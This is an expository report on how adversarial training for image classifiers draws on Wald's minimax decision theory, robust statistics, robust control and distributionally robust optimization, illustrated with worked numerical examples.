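# Robust optimization and minimax decision theory before deep learning, and what adversarial training took from them

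## What is adversarial training, and which older theories stand behind it?

Adversarial training is a way of fitting a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do not change its answers. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its error on each example. In adversarial training, the algorithm first alters the example, within fixed limits, to make the model's error as large as it can, and then adjusts the model to reduce that error. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that a change too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network mislabel a picture. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after a little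 noise is added.

The best-known account of adversarial training is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues. They wrote the method as a single optimization problem and briefly noted that such problems have a long history in robust optimization, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) still presents adversarial training as a robust optimization problem. Statisticians, control engineers and operations researchers had each built a theory of worst cases decades before deep learning.

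### A classifier for images of two pixels

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns one of several labels. Its behaviour depends on parameters $\theta$, which training adjusts. A neural network is a classifier that passes its input through many layers of simple functions, often with millions of parameters. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is small when the classifier confidently gives the correct label $y$ and large when it confidently gives a wrong one.

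Two pixels are enough to show all of this. Let each brightness lie between 0 and 1, let the labels be "cat" and "dog", and let the classifier compute a score

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

answering "cat" when $s$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The parameters are the two weights, say $w = (2, -1)$. Image A, a cat, is $(0.5, 0.75)$, so its score is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ and the answer is right. Image B, a dog, is $(0.2, 0.8)$, with a score of $-0.4$, also right. A common loss for such a classifier is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ for a cat and $\log(1 + e^{s})$ for a dog, with natural logarithms. That gives 0.576 on A and 0.513 on B.

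The expected loss is the average loss over every possible image, with each image weighted by its probability. Nobody knows those probabilities, so training instead minimizes the average loss over a finite set of examples, which is 0.544 here. Neither average gives special weight to the image near A with the highest loss, which is the one an attacker would pick. In their 2018 lecture, Mądry and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are unsurprising because ordinary training never accounts for an attacker.

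A norm measures the size of a change $\delta$, which lets us say how close two inputs are. The maximum norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, and the Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the straight-line length of $\delta$. All changes whose norm is at most ε form a norm ball. Throughout, ε denotes this perturbation radius, the largest allowed change to one input. With two pixels, the maximum-norm ball is a square of side 2ε, and the Euclidean ball is a disc that just fits inside the square.

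Now let ε be 0.1. Under the maximum norm, the most damaging change to A darkens the first pixel by 0.1 and brightens the second by 0.1. This gives $(0.4, 0.85)$, with a score of $-0.05$, so the classifier now labels the cat a dog. The drop in score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, and the same formula holds for a linear score on any number of pixels. Large images are easy to attack partly because every extra pixel with a nonzero weight adds to the drop, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

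Under the Euclidean norm the largest possible drop is only $0.1 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 0.224$, so the score stays at or above 0.026 and A is still classified as a cat. The same classifier, on the same image and with the same ε, fails under one norm but not the other, so a perturbation radius means little without its norm.

Either ball only approximates the set of pictures that look the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and shifts of a picture among the natural changes that norm balls miss, and in the 2017 paper they had already named better measures of perceptual similarity as a direction for future work.

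### The objective

Adversarial training minimizes the following quantity over the parameters:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs and labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value over it. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

The inner problem, the maximization, is to find the allowed change to one image that raises the loss the most while the parameters stay fixed. This is the same problem as attacking a given classifier. For image A, the worst change in the maximum-norm ball raises the loss from 0.576 to 0.718. For image B, the worst change leads to $(0.3, 0.7)$ and raises the loss from 0.513 to 0.644.

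The outer problem is to find the parameters that minimize the average of those worst losses. With $w = (2, -1)$ that average is 0.681. If training raises the first weight to 2.2, the attacked scores become 0.03 for the cat and $-0.04$ for the dog, so the model classifies both images correctly even under attack, and the average drops to 0.676. In a real network the worst change to each image depends on the current parameters, so the algorithm has to compute new attacks after each update.

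The formula handles uncertainty in two ways. It averages the loss over images drawn at random from a distribution, but it assumes the worst perturbation for each image. An operator who cares about the single worst image would want a different formula.

This objective attracted Mądry and colleagues because it carries a guarantee. If the loss on an image is small for the worst allowed perturbation, it is small for every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the ball can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. This argument requires the true inner maximum. A search that stops early may miss it, so a low loss under such a search shows only that this search failed to find a damaging perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reflects this gap between the guarantee and practice. It describes adversarial training as the most effective route to robust classifiers,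 based on a great deal of empirical evidence, but notes that successful robust training methods typically offer no guarantee of performance outside the training samples.

Mądry and colleagues call their min-max objective a saddle point problem. The name is loose, because a min-max problem need not have a saddle point. A saddle point is a pair of choices, one for each side, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

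### Why the shape of the loss matters

Whether anyone can find the true maximum, or the true minimum outside it, depends largely on convexity. A function $f$ is convex if, for any two points $a$ and $b$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$f((1-t)a + tb) \le (1-t)f(a) + t f(b).$$

The straight line joining any two points on the graph of a convex function never dips below the graph. Farina (2025), in *The special case of convex functions*, suggests picturing a bowl. A concave function is shaped like an upside-down bowl.

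Every local minimum of a convex, or bowl-shaped, function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that only moves downhill cannot settle in the wrong place. Maximizing a concave function is the same problem with the sign flipped. In their 2004 textbook on convex optimization, Boyd and Vandenberghe report that the standard methods almost always need between 10 and 100 steps, and that a desktop computer of the time could solve problems with hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints in at most a few tens of seconds. They write that general nonlinear problems have no effective methods, and that even ten variables can be extremely challenging.

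Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves how hard it can be to find a function's minimum. Suppose a method can learn about the function only by asking for its value at chosen points of an $n$-dimensional box, and an opponent answers every question with zero. If the box is divided into small cubes and the method asks fewer questions than there are cubes, some cube contains no question, and the opponent can reveal afterwards that the function had a dip there. When the function can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the maximum norm and the method must come within $\tau$ of the true minimum, it needs at least $(K/2\tau)^n$ questions. For $K = 2$, $\tau = 0.01$ and ten variables, that is $10^{20}$ questions, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion questions a second. A small colour photograph has thousands of variables.

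That bound applies to the worst function in the class. It does not prove that any given neural network is hard to attack or train, so methods without a proof may still work in practice.

The two-pixel classifier is an easy case. Its loss is convex in the weights for any fixed image and perturbation, and the maximum of a collection of convex functions is also convex, as Farina notes. The worst-case loss is therefore convex in the weights, and training against the attacker is still a convex problem. The attacker's maximization also has a formula for its solution, because the score is linear in the perturbation. A neural network has neither advantage. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their problem combined a non-convex minimization with a non-concave maximization, but they argued from experiments that gradient methods work anyway.

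### Four older theories of the worst case

In the theory Wald developed from 1939 onwards, a statistician must choose a rule for turning data into decisions without knowing which state of the world produces the data. A minimax rule is one whose largest expected loss over all states is smallest.

Peter Huber's robust statistics deals with bad data. His 1964 model, described in Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), assumes that observations come from the mixture $(1-\eta)F + \eta G$, where $F$ is the true distribution, $G$ is an arbitrary contaminating distribution, and η is the contaminated share. One misplaced decimal point among ten measurements makes η equal to 0.1, and it can shift their average by a large amount while barely changing the median. Huber wrote ε for this share, but this report uses η because ε already stands for the perturbation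 radius.

Engineers developed robust control for designing feedback controllers, devices such as autopilots that keep correcting a system while it runs. An autopilot is designed from a mathematical model that never quite matches the real aircraft. Robust control therefore aims to keep the system stable, and its performance acceptable, for every system within a stated range of the model. One branch, H-infinity control, measures performance by gain, the largest factor by which a system can amplify the size of its input signal. A classifier has a defect related to high gain if a tiny change in its input can change its answer.

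Robust optimization concerns planning problems with uncertain data, such as prices, demands or returns. In 1973, Allen Soyster proposed protecting a plan against every value of the data in a given set, called the uncertainty set. Little followed until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, and separately Laurent El Ghaoui with co-workers, revived the idea. In *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) credit robust control with much of the motivation and give computational speed as a second motive, unrelated to caution.

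Their opening example is an investor who divides money among ten risky assets, using 300 months of past returns, and wants a high expected return with a low chance of loss. Solving that problem exactly, with the chance of loss expressed as a probability, took about 5.2 hours for 8 instances. When they replaced the probability with an uncertainty set, they solved 600 instances in under ten minutes. For two of the three kinds of set they tried, the exact solution's probability of loss was at best only 2 to 3 percent lower than the robust solution's. The third kind was overly cautious on the original data but held up best when they perturbed the returns. The robust versions were fast to solve because they were all convex problems.

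Kuhn and colleagues also describe a hybrid, distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in a given set. They trace it to statistics, operations research and control theory, and consider adversarial training a related method.

The table compares adversarial training with the four theories. The middle column matters more than it may seem to, because a designer can react to the trouble only if they see it before deciding.

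| Theory | What is uncertain | When it comes to light | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A change of size at most ε to each input | After training, when the model meets the changed input | With exact inner maxima, a known average worst-case loss on the training data; with approximate ones, only resistance to the attacks tried |
| Wald's minimax rules | The state of the world that produces the data | Never directly; the statistician fixes the rule, then sees data from that state | An expected loss below a known ceiling in every state |
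| Huber's robust statistics | The source of a share η of the observations | Before the estimate, but unmarked: the bad values already sit in the sample | A limit on the estimator's error for every contamination the model allows |
| Robust control | How far the real system departs from its model, and which disturbances strike it | While the system runs | Stability and a ceiling on gain for every system in the set |
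| Robust optimization | The data of the problem, such as prices or returns | After the decision, in the basic one-stage form | Every constraint holds for every member of the uncertainty set |

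## What is a minimax decision rule, and when is it sensible?

An inspector must accept or reject a whole lot of manufactured goods, of which an unknown proportion $p$ is defective. Testing every item would cost too much, so the inspector tests a random sample and decides from the result. Wald (1950) used this problem in *Statistical Decision Functions* to introduce a theory that treats hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of decision-making under uncertainty.

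### Loss, risk and the choice of a rule

The inspector's unknown state of nature is $p$. In general, the state is the probability distribution $F$ that produces the data, and the statistician knows only that $F$ belongs to some given class. The loss $L(F, a)$ measures how bad decision $a$ is when the state is $F$. Wald's inspector wants to accept the lot if $p$ is below some value $p_0$ and reject it otherwise. The loss is $c_1(p - p_0)$ for accepting a bad lot, $c_2(p_0 - p)$ for rejecting a good one, and zero for the right decision.

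A decision rule $d$ assigns a decision to every possible sample, for example "accept if at most two of fifty items fail". Wald's definition also covered rules for when to stop testing, and rules that leave part of the decision to chance. The risk of a rule in a given state is its expected loss there:

$$R(F, d) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim F}\big[L(F, d(X))\big].$$

Wald added the expected cost of collecting the data, which drops out when every rule under comparison uses the same sample.

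A rule has a risk in each state, so comparing two rules means comparing two risk curves. Sometimes one curve never rises above the other. In one of Wald's examples, an experimenter takes nine measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and must decide whether its mean is negative. The experimenter can use the sign of the average or the sign of the median. If the true mean is 0.5, the average has the wrong sign with probability 0.067 and the median with probability 0.110. The average never does worse, and it does better whenever the true mean is far enough from zero for a mistake to carry a loss. Wald called such a rule uniformly better, and he called a rule admissible if no other rule is uniformly better.

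More often the curves cross, and then admissibility does not settle the choice. If the statistician has a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the states that holds before the data come in, there is a natural way to proceed: average each rule's risk over the prior and take the rule with the lowest average. This is the Bayes rule for that prior. A minimax rule, which keeps the largest risk as small as possible, needs no prior. It solves

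$$\min_{d}\; \max_{F}\; R(F, d).$$

Wald studied minimax rules for two reasons. He thought them reasonable when no prior exists or when the experimenter does not know it, which he took to be the usual situation, and they helped him prove theorems about other rules. The most important of these theorems is that, under general conditions, any rule that is not a Bayes rule for some prior (or a limiting case of one) is uniformly worse than one that is. Under weak conditions, a minimax rule is itself the Bayes rule for a least favourable prior, the prior that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible. A statistician who refuses to name a prior and uses a minimax rule therefore makes the same decisions as one who holds the least favourable prior. Much of the later argument over the minimax criterion is about whether a statistician should act as if they held that prior.

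### A game against Nature, and a disputed debt

Wald also described the decision problem as a zero-sum game. Nature chooses the state, the experimenter chooses the rule, and the risk is the experimenter's loss and Nature's gain. A prior is then a mixed strategy for Nature, meaning a random choice among states with fixed probabilities. John von Neumann had proved the first general minimax theorem for zero-sum games in a 1928 paper.

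Scholars disagree about how much Wald owed to that paper. The *International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences* (2008), in *Abraham Wald*, mentions a current difference of opinion without taking a side, but the entry is older than its date suggests, since MacTutor's *Abraham Wald* lists it under 1968. The case for independence rests on Wald's first paper on the subject, from 1939. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, points out that it made no reference to game theory, and that Wald's only stated reason for the criterion was that minimizing the largest risk seemed reasonable under such severe uncertainty. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds that the 1939 paper already contained loss, risk, admissibility and the Bayes and minimax solutions, though not always under those names. He grants that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on games influenced the theory's final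 form.

Wald's own account fits this. In the historical note to his book, he dates the link with games to his 1945 paper, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. The evidence on the other side is only circumstantial. Wald spent the 1930s in Vienna, where Morgenstern headed the institute that employed him, so he could easily have heard of von Neumann's result without citing it. The dates suggest that Wald had the criterion by 1939 and adopted the mathematics of game theory later. Neither Wald nor von Neumann was the first to minimize a maximum. Sniedovich traces the idea to the eighteenth century, when Johann Heinrich Lambert proposed choosing the solution with the smallest maximum error in land surveying but admitted that he had no general method for finding it.

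The later papers dealt with whether minimax rules exist. Wald first required the class of possible distributions to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded), which excludes even the class of all normal distributions with variance 1. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, a 1949 article with the same title as the book, Wald dropped that requirement and proved that minimax rules exist under much weaker conditions.

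### Estimating a proportion

Suppose the inspector wants to estimate $p$ itself. Of $n$ items drawn independently, $X$ are defective, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. The usual estimate is $X/n$. It is right on average, so its risk is its variance, $p(1-p)/n$. This is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $1/(4n)$.

To find the minimax rule, look at estimates that pull $X/n$ towards one half. Pretend that the sample contained $m$ extra defective items and $m$ extra sound ones, and use

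$$d_m(X) = \frac{X + m}{n + 2m}.$$

This estimate has a bias of $m(1-2p)/(n+2m)$ and a variance of $np(1-p)/(n+2m)^2$. The risk is the squared bias plus the variance. Since $(1-2p)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$, the sum simplifies to

$$R(p, d_m) = \frac{m^2 + (n - 4m^2)\,p(1-p)}{(n+2m)^2}.$$

The state $p$ appears only in the product $(n - 4m^2)\,p(1-p)$, and that vanishes if $m = \sqrt{n}/2$. The estimate is then

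$$d^*(X) = \frac{X + \sqrt{n}/2}{n + \sqrt{n}},$$

and its risk is $1/\big(4(1+\sqrt{n})^2\big)$ whatever the true proportion may be.

Constant risk does not make a rule minimax. Always having the same terrible risk would also be constant. What completes the argument is that $d^*$ is also a Bayes rule. Take the prior whose density is proportional to $p^{m-1}(1-p)^{m-1}$, which statisticians call the Beta$(m, m)$ distribution. Seeing $X$ defective items multiplies this density by $p^{X}(1-p)^{n-X}$, and the mean of the resulting distribution is $(X+m)/(n+2m)$. Under squared error the best single guess is the mean, so $d_m$ is the Bayes rule for this prior $\pi$. Now let $m = \sqrt{n}/2$ and let $d'$ be any other rule. Then

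$$\max_p R(p, d') \;\ge\; \int R(p, d')\,\pi(p)\,dp \;\ge\; \int R(p, d^*)\,\pi(p)\,dp \;=\; \max_p R(p, d^*).$$

The first inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. The second holds because $d^*$ has the lowest average risk under $\pi$. The equality holds because the risk of $d^*$ is constant, so its average and maximum are equal. Therefore, no rule can have a smaller maximum risk than $d^*$. The prior $\pi$ is also least favourable, because $d^*$ has the same average risk under any other prior, and the best rule for that prior has an average risk no higher than that. Wald gave the general form of this argument in his book, as an easy way to find minimax rules.

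For $n = 100$ the minimax estimate is $(X+5)/110$. Its risk is $1/484 \approx 0.00207$ for every $p$, while the usual estimate's risk reaches a maximum of $1/400 = 0.0025$. These risks correspond to typical errors of about 4.5 and 5 percentage points. The usual estimate has the lower risk when $p(1-p)/100 < 1/484$, which holds when $p$ is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71.

Outside the middle range, the difference can be large. An inspector who finds 2 defective items in 100 would report 2 percent by the usual estimate and 6.4 percent by the minimax one. The table gives the risks, in thousandths, of three estimates for $n = 100$. The third, $d_1$, is the Bayes rule for a prior that makes all proportions equally likely.

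| Estimate | Largest risk | Average risk if all proportions are equally likely | Risk if $p = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, $X/100$ | 2.50 | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| Minimax, $(X+5)/110$ | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| $d_1$, $(X+1)/102$ | 2.40 | 1.63 | 0.28 |

The minimax rule reduces the largest risk by 17 percent, but at $p = 0.02$ its risk is about ten times that of the usual estimate. The tradeoff looks worse with a larger sample. With 10,000 items, the rule reduces the largest risk by only 2 percent, and the usual estimate does better unless the true proportion is between about 0.43 and 0.57.

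### Objections to the criterion

Wald himself raised the most obvious objection, that one can hardly say Nature wishes to maximize the risk, but he thought it perhaps not unreasonable for the experimenter to behave as if she did. The economist Kenneth Arrow was less accepting. In a 1951 example that Sniedovich reproduces, an action $A_1$ pays 100 under hypothesis $H_1$ and nothing under $H_2$, while $A_2$ pays 1 under either. The criterion recommends $A_2$ because its worst outcome is better. Arrow found this unreasonable, because Nature has no motive for making $H_2$ true to spite someone who chose $A_1$.

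The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent answer, in a passage Sniedovich quotes from their 2007 book on robustness, that their malevolent Nature is only a device for computing a lower bound on how well a rule performs. This justifies computing the bound, but as Sniedovich replies, it leaves open which rule to choose once the bounds are known. The bounds of 1 for $A_2$ and 0 for $A_1$ are correct, but most people would still choose $A_1$.

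Leonard Savage, later the best-known advocate of Bayesian methods, proposed a fix in 1951. He defined the regret of an action in a given state as the difference between the best payoff available in that state and the action's own payoff. His rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. In Arrow's example, $A_1$ has a regret of 0 under $H_1$ and 1 under $H_2$, while $A_2$ has regrets of 99 and 0, so $A_1$ is the minimax regret choice.

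The two criteria can disagree sharply on less contrived problems. Sniedovich gives the costs of five levels of protection for a public facility against natural disasters. Each total below is the price of the protection plus the cost of the remaining damage, in millions of dollars, and the regrets are calculated from the totals.

| Protection | Total cost in five scenarios, mildest first | Largest cost | Largest regret |
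|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2, 5, 9, 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Low | 1, 1, 5, 8, 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Medium | 3, 3, 3, 8, 14 | 14 | 3 |
| High | 6, 6, 6, 6, 13 | 13 | 6 |
| Very high | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 |

The minimax choice is very high protection, which has the largest regret. It saves one million over high protection in the worst scenario but costs six million more in each of the others. Minimax regret leads to low or medium protection.

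In the proportion example, however, minimizing the maximum regret gives the same rule as minimizing the maximum risk. For any given $p$, the rule that ignores the data and always answers $p$ has no risk, so the regret of an estimate equals its risk and the minimax regret rule is again $d^*$. Regret also equals risk in the inspector's choice between accepting and rejecting a lot, because Wald set the loss of the right decision to zero. Arrow's example is therefore persuasive partly because it is stated in payoffs. If the loss were the shortfall from the best action in each state, Wald's criterion would also recommend $A_1$.

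Minimax regret also has the defect that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the choice between two others. Suppose action $A$ pays 8 in one state and 0 in another, and $B$ pays 2 and 4. Their largest regrets are 4 and 6, so the rule selects $A$. Adding an action $C$ that pays 1 and 7 changes the largest regrets to 7 for $A$, 6 for $B$ and 7 for $C$, so the rule now selects $B$.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between pessimism and optimism. His rule scores each action by $\lambda$ times its worst payoff plus $1-\lambda$ times its best, where $\lambda$ measures how pessimistic the decision maker is. In Arrow's example $A_1$ scores $100(1-\lambda)$ and $A_2$ scores 1, so only someone with $\lambda$ above 0.99 would choose $A_2$. It is unclear how to choose $\lambda$, and the score ignores every outcome between the two extremes.

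I find the 1952 proposal of Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann more useful.

Sniedovich quotes the two statisticians' rule, which is to consider only procedures whose largest risk exceeds the minimax risk by no more than a chosen amount, and to choose the one among them with the lowest average risk under a guessed prior. If the inspector with 100 items will tolerate a largest risk 17 percent above the minimax risk and guesses that all proportions are equally likely, the rule gives $d_1$. The largest risk of $d_1$ is 16 percent above that of the minimax rule, but its risk at $p = 0.02$ is about a seventh of the minimax rule's.

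Bayesians object to the minimax approach itself, and in 1961 Savage called the theory an acknowledged failure as a way of keeping subjective opinion out of statistics. In the proportion example, the prior implied by the minimax estimate depends on the sample size. With 100 items, the inspector acts like someone who is about 95 percent sure, before testing anything, that the proportion lies between 0.21 and 0.79. With 10,000 items, that range narrows to between about 0.40 and 0.60. But nobody's honest opinion about a lot of goods depends on how many items they are going to test. The minimax statistician can reply that the prior $\pi$ is only a step in a proof, not an opinion. The estimate is the same either way, though, and a factory whose defect rates are usually near 2 percent would be foolish to use it.

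### When there is a real attacker

Arrow's objection loses its force if an opponent who wants the payoff to be low chooses between $H_1$ and $H_2$ after seeing the action. The opponent will choose $H_2$ against $A_1$, which then earns nothing, while $A_2$ would earn 1. Sniedovich describes Wald's kind of model in this order, with the decision maker moving first and Nature responding with the worst state for that decision. The model describes a spammer testing messages against a published filter fairly well, but it describes the weather poorly because the weather does not respond to the decision.

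The repairs to the minimax criterion work badly against an attacker. Minimax regret still selects $A_1$ because it counts a missed gain of 99 that the attacker would never have allowed. Hurwicz's score gives weight to a best outcome that the attacker can prevent.

The Bayesian objection still holds in part, because attackers are not always present. Suppose an attacker turns up with probability $q$, and the two hypotheses are otherwise equally likely. Then $A_1$ earns $50(1-q)$ on average, which is more than 1 when $q$ is below 0.98. A defender who can estimate $q$ should use it. But an attacker's behaviour depends on the defence, whereas a lot's defect rate normally does not depend on the decision rule. If a defender switches to $A_1$ because attacks have been rare, attacks become more profitable and may become more common, so past frequencies are a weaker guide than they would be against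 Nature.

A real attacker may also want something other than the defender's greatest loss. In Wald's inspection problem, a dishonest supplier profits when the inspector accepts a bad lot, but both lose when the inspector rejects a good one. The minimax rule guards against both mistakes, although the supplier is trying to cause only the first. The rule's upper bound on risk still holds, since it covers every state regardless of motive. But an inspector who knows what the supplier wants can do better by rejecting lots more readily.

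## Is the adversarial training objective the one Wald studied?

When Mądry and colleagues traced their formulation back to Wald, they cited three of his works: the 1939 paper, the 1945 paper on minimizing the maximum risk, and a reprint of the 1949 article. They did not explain how the objectives correspond. Side by side, Wald's on the left and adversarial training's on the right, the two look different:

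$$\min_{d}\;\max_{F}\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim F}\big[L(F,d(X))\big] \qquad\qquad \min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Wald averages first and then looks for the worst distribution. Adversarial training finds the worst perturbation of each input first and then averages.

The order of maximizing and averaging matters. In the two-pixel example, cat A scores 0.25 and dog B scores −0.4. If the only disturbance is a badly calibrated camera that changes every picture in the same way, by at most 0.1 per pixel, then Wald's unknown state is the camera's error. An error that lowers the cat's score also lowers the dog's, which makes the dog easier to recognize, so the worst error raises the average loss only from 0.544 to 0.561. An attacker who can change each picture separately raises it to 0.681. In general, the average of the maxima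 is never smaller than the maximum of the average.

### Moving a whole distribution

The two objectives agree if Wald's states are all the possible plans of attack. A plan $m$ assigns a perturbation $m(x,y)$ of size at most ε to every labelled picture $(x,y)$, and the risk of the classifier θ under that plan is $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta, x+m(x,y), y)]$. Since a plan can treat every picture separately, the worst plan uses the worst perturbation on each one. Its risk is therefore the average of the separate maxima, which is the quantity adversarial training minimizes.

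A plan of attack turns the distribution of clean pictures into a distribution of attacked ones, so the same fact has a version in terms of distributions. Picture a distribution as a pile of sand, and turn one pile into another by carrying grains. The ∞-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$ between the piles is the smallest limit on distance that still lets someone finish the job with no grain travelling further. The distributions within $W_\infty$ distance ε of $\mathcal{D}$ are therefore those that an attacker can reach by moving every input at most ε, and

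$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] \;=\; \max_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,\mathcal{D})\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big].$$

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a short proof for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. The right side is at least as large as the left because moving each input to its worst nearby point produces one of the allowed distributions $Q$. It is no larger because every $Q$ in the ball can be produced by moving inputs $x$ to points $x'$ at most ε away, and the loss at $x'$ cannot exceed the maximum loss within ε of $x$.

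The equality needs two conditions. First, the attacker may move pictures but may not relabel them, so Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, take a separate ball around the distribution of inputs for each label. Without that restriction, an attacker could leave every picture alone and swap the labels of cats and dogs. Second, the worst loss near each point must be a function with a well-defined average, which some contrived losses violate. For inputs that are lists of real numbers, Pydi and Jog show that it is enough for the loss to be Lebesgue measurable in the input, as any loss computed by a neural network is. If the loss is upper semi-continuous, meaning that it never jumps downward at a limit point, a plan of attack of the kind described above attains the maximum.

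According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), Matthew Staib and Stefanie Jegelka had already suggested in 2017 that robustness to changes in the distribution generalizes robustness to adversarial examples. Pydi and Jog mainly added rigour, since they found that some theoretical papers had relied on incorrect proofs or insufficient assumptions.

### Where the match with Wald stops

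Adversarial training solves a problem of Wald's form, but with an unusual set of states. The objective takes the distribution of clean pictures and labels as given and leaves only the attack unknown, whereas Wald's statistician would typically not know that distribution either. In Wald's terms, the objective is Bayesian about pictures and labels and minimax only about the perturbation.

Nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$, and Wald's theory accounts for this, but the adversarial objective does not. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *Towards Machine Wald*, define an estimator's error as an average over the random samples it might receive, then ask how large this error can be over all distributions compatible with what is known. The machine learning counterpart would score the whole training procedure, from sample to finished classifier, under the worst possible $\mathcal{D}$. Adversarial training scores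 only the classifier, on the examples used to fit it.

Adversarial training also treats the correct answer differently. Wald's loss depends on the true state, so a decision that suits the state has zero loss. In adversarial training the label stays fixed while the image changes, even if the image changes so much that another label would be right. Pydi and Jog point out that even a perfect classifier can then have a positive error rate under attack, and that the error rate can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) contrasts this with another definition, under which the best classifier can have an adversarial risk of zero. The fixed-label definition is reasonable when ε is too small to change what an image shows, and misleading otherwise.

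### From Scarf's inventory problem to Wasserstein sets

Kuhn and colleagues date the beginning of distributionally robust optimization, which guards against the worst distribution in a set, to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on inventory. A retailer buys a product at 2 dollars a unit, sells it at 10, and must place the order before knowing the demand. Unsold units are worthless. The retailer knows only that demand has a mean $\mu$ of 100 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20. Scarf looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution that has this mean and standard deviation. With cost $c$ and price $p$, the answer is

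$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right) = 100 + 10\,(2 - 0.5) = 115,$$

as long as it is worth ordering anything at all. The worst distribution for this order puts demand at 90 with probability 0.8 and at 140 with probability 0.2, which gives an expected profit of 720 dollars. An order of 100 guarantees only 700.

In *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) argue that the order matters in practice, not the distribution behind it. They are responding to critics who call the model too conservative because nobody expects demand to take just two values. Their argument holds in this example. If demand follows a normal distribution, the robust order earns 743.8 dollars on average, compared with 744.0 for the best possible order.

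As Kuhn and colleagues explain, Scarf's set always contains implausible distributions, however much data the retailer collects, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. In the 2010s researchers therefore turned to sets of distributions near the observed data. Some of these sets use divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite collection of pictures contains only reweightings of that collection, so an attacker could make hard pictures more common but could never show a new one. This is why *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close links between adversarial training and Wasserstein sets but no strong theoretical connection with divergence sets.

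Wasserstein sets allow the data points themselves to move. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(Q,P) = \Big(\min\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|x-x'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the minimum is over all ways of carrying the sand of $P$ to form $Q$. Order 1 limits the average distance, and the limit as $p$ grows is the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

The radius of such a set usually compensates for limited data. Kuhn and colleagues note that if it shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the robust problem eventually becomes the ordinary one under the true distribution. There is no reason to shrink an adversarial perturbation radius in this way, because more data does not weaken the attacker.

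### A budget for each input, or one for all of them

The order of the distance determines how the attacker may divide the perturbation budget among inputs. Suppose a classifier labels ten inputs correctly, and they lie 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 2.0 from the decision boundary. Count an input as flipped once it reaches the boundary. If the attacker may move each input by at most 0.6, the three nearest flip and the error rate under attack is 30 percent. The nearest input needs to move only 0.2, but the attacker cannot use the remaining 0.4 to move another input further.

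Now let 0.6 be the average movement, so that the attacker has 6.0 to spend across all ten. The cheapest plan starts with the nearest inputs. Flipping the first seven costs

$$0.2+0.4+0.6+0.8+1.0+1.2+1.4 = 5.6,$$

and leaves 0.4. The eighth input needs 1.6, so the attacker can afford a quarter of it. That makes sense for a distribution, which can move a quarter of the probability at a point, or for an attacker who strikes that input one time in four. The error rate is 72.5 percent. Intermediate orders give intermediate results:

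| What the budget of 0.6 limits | Order of the distance | Inputs flipped, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| The average distance | 1 | 7.25 |
| The root mean square distance | 2 | 5.97 |
| The tenth root of the average tenth power | 10 | 3.51 |
| The largest distance | ∞ | 3 |

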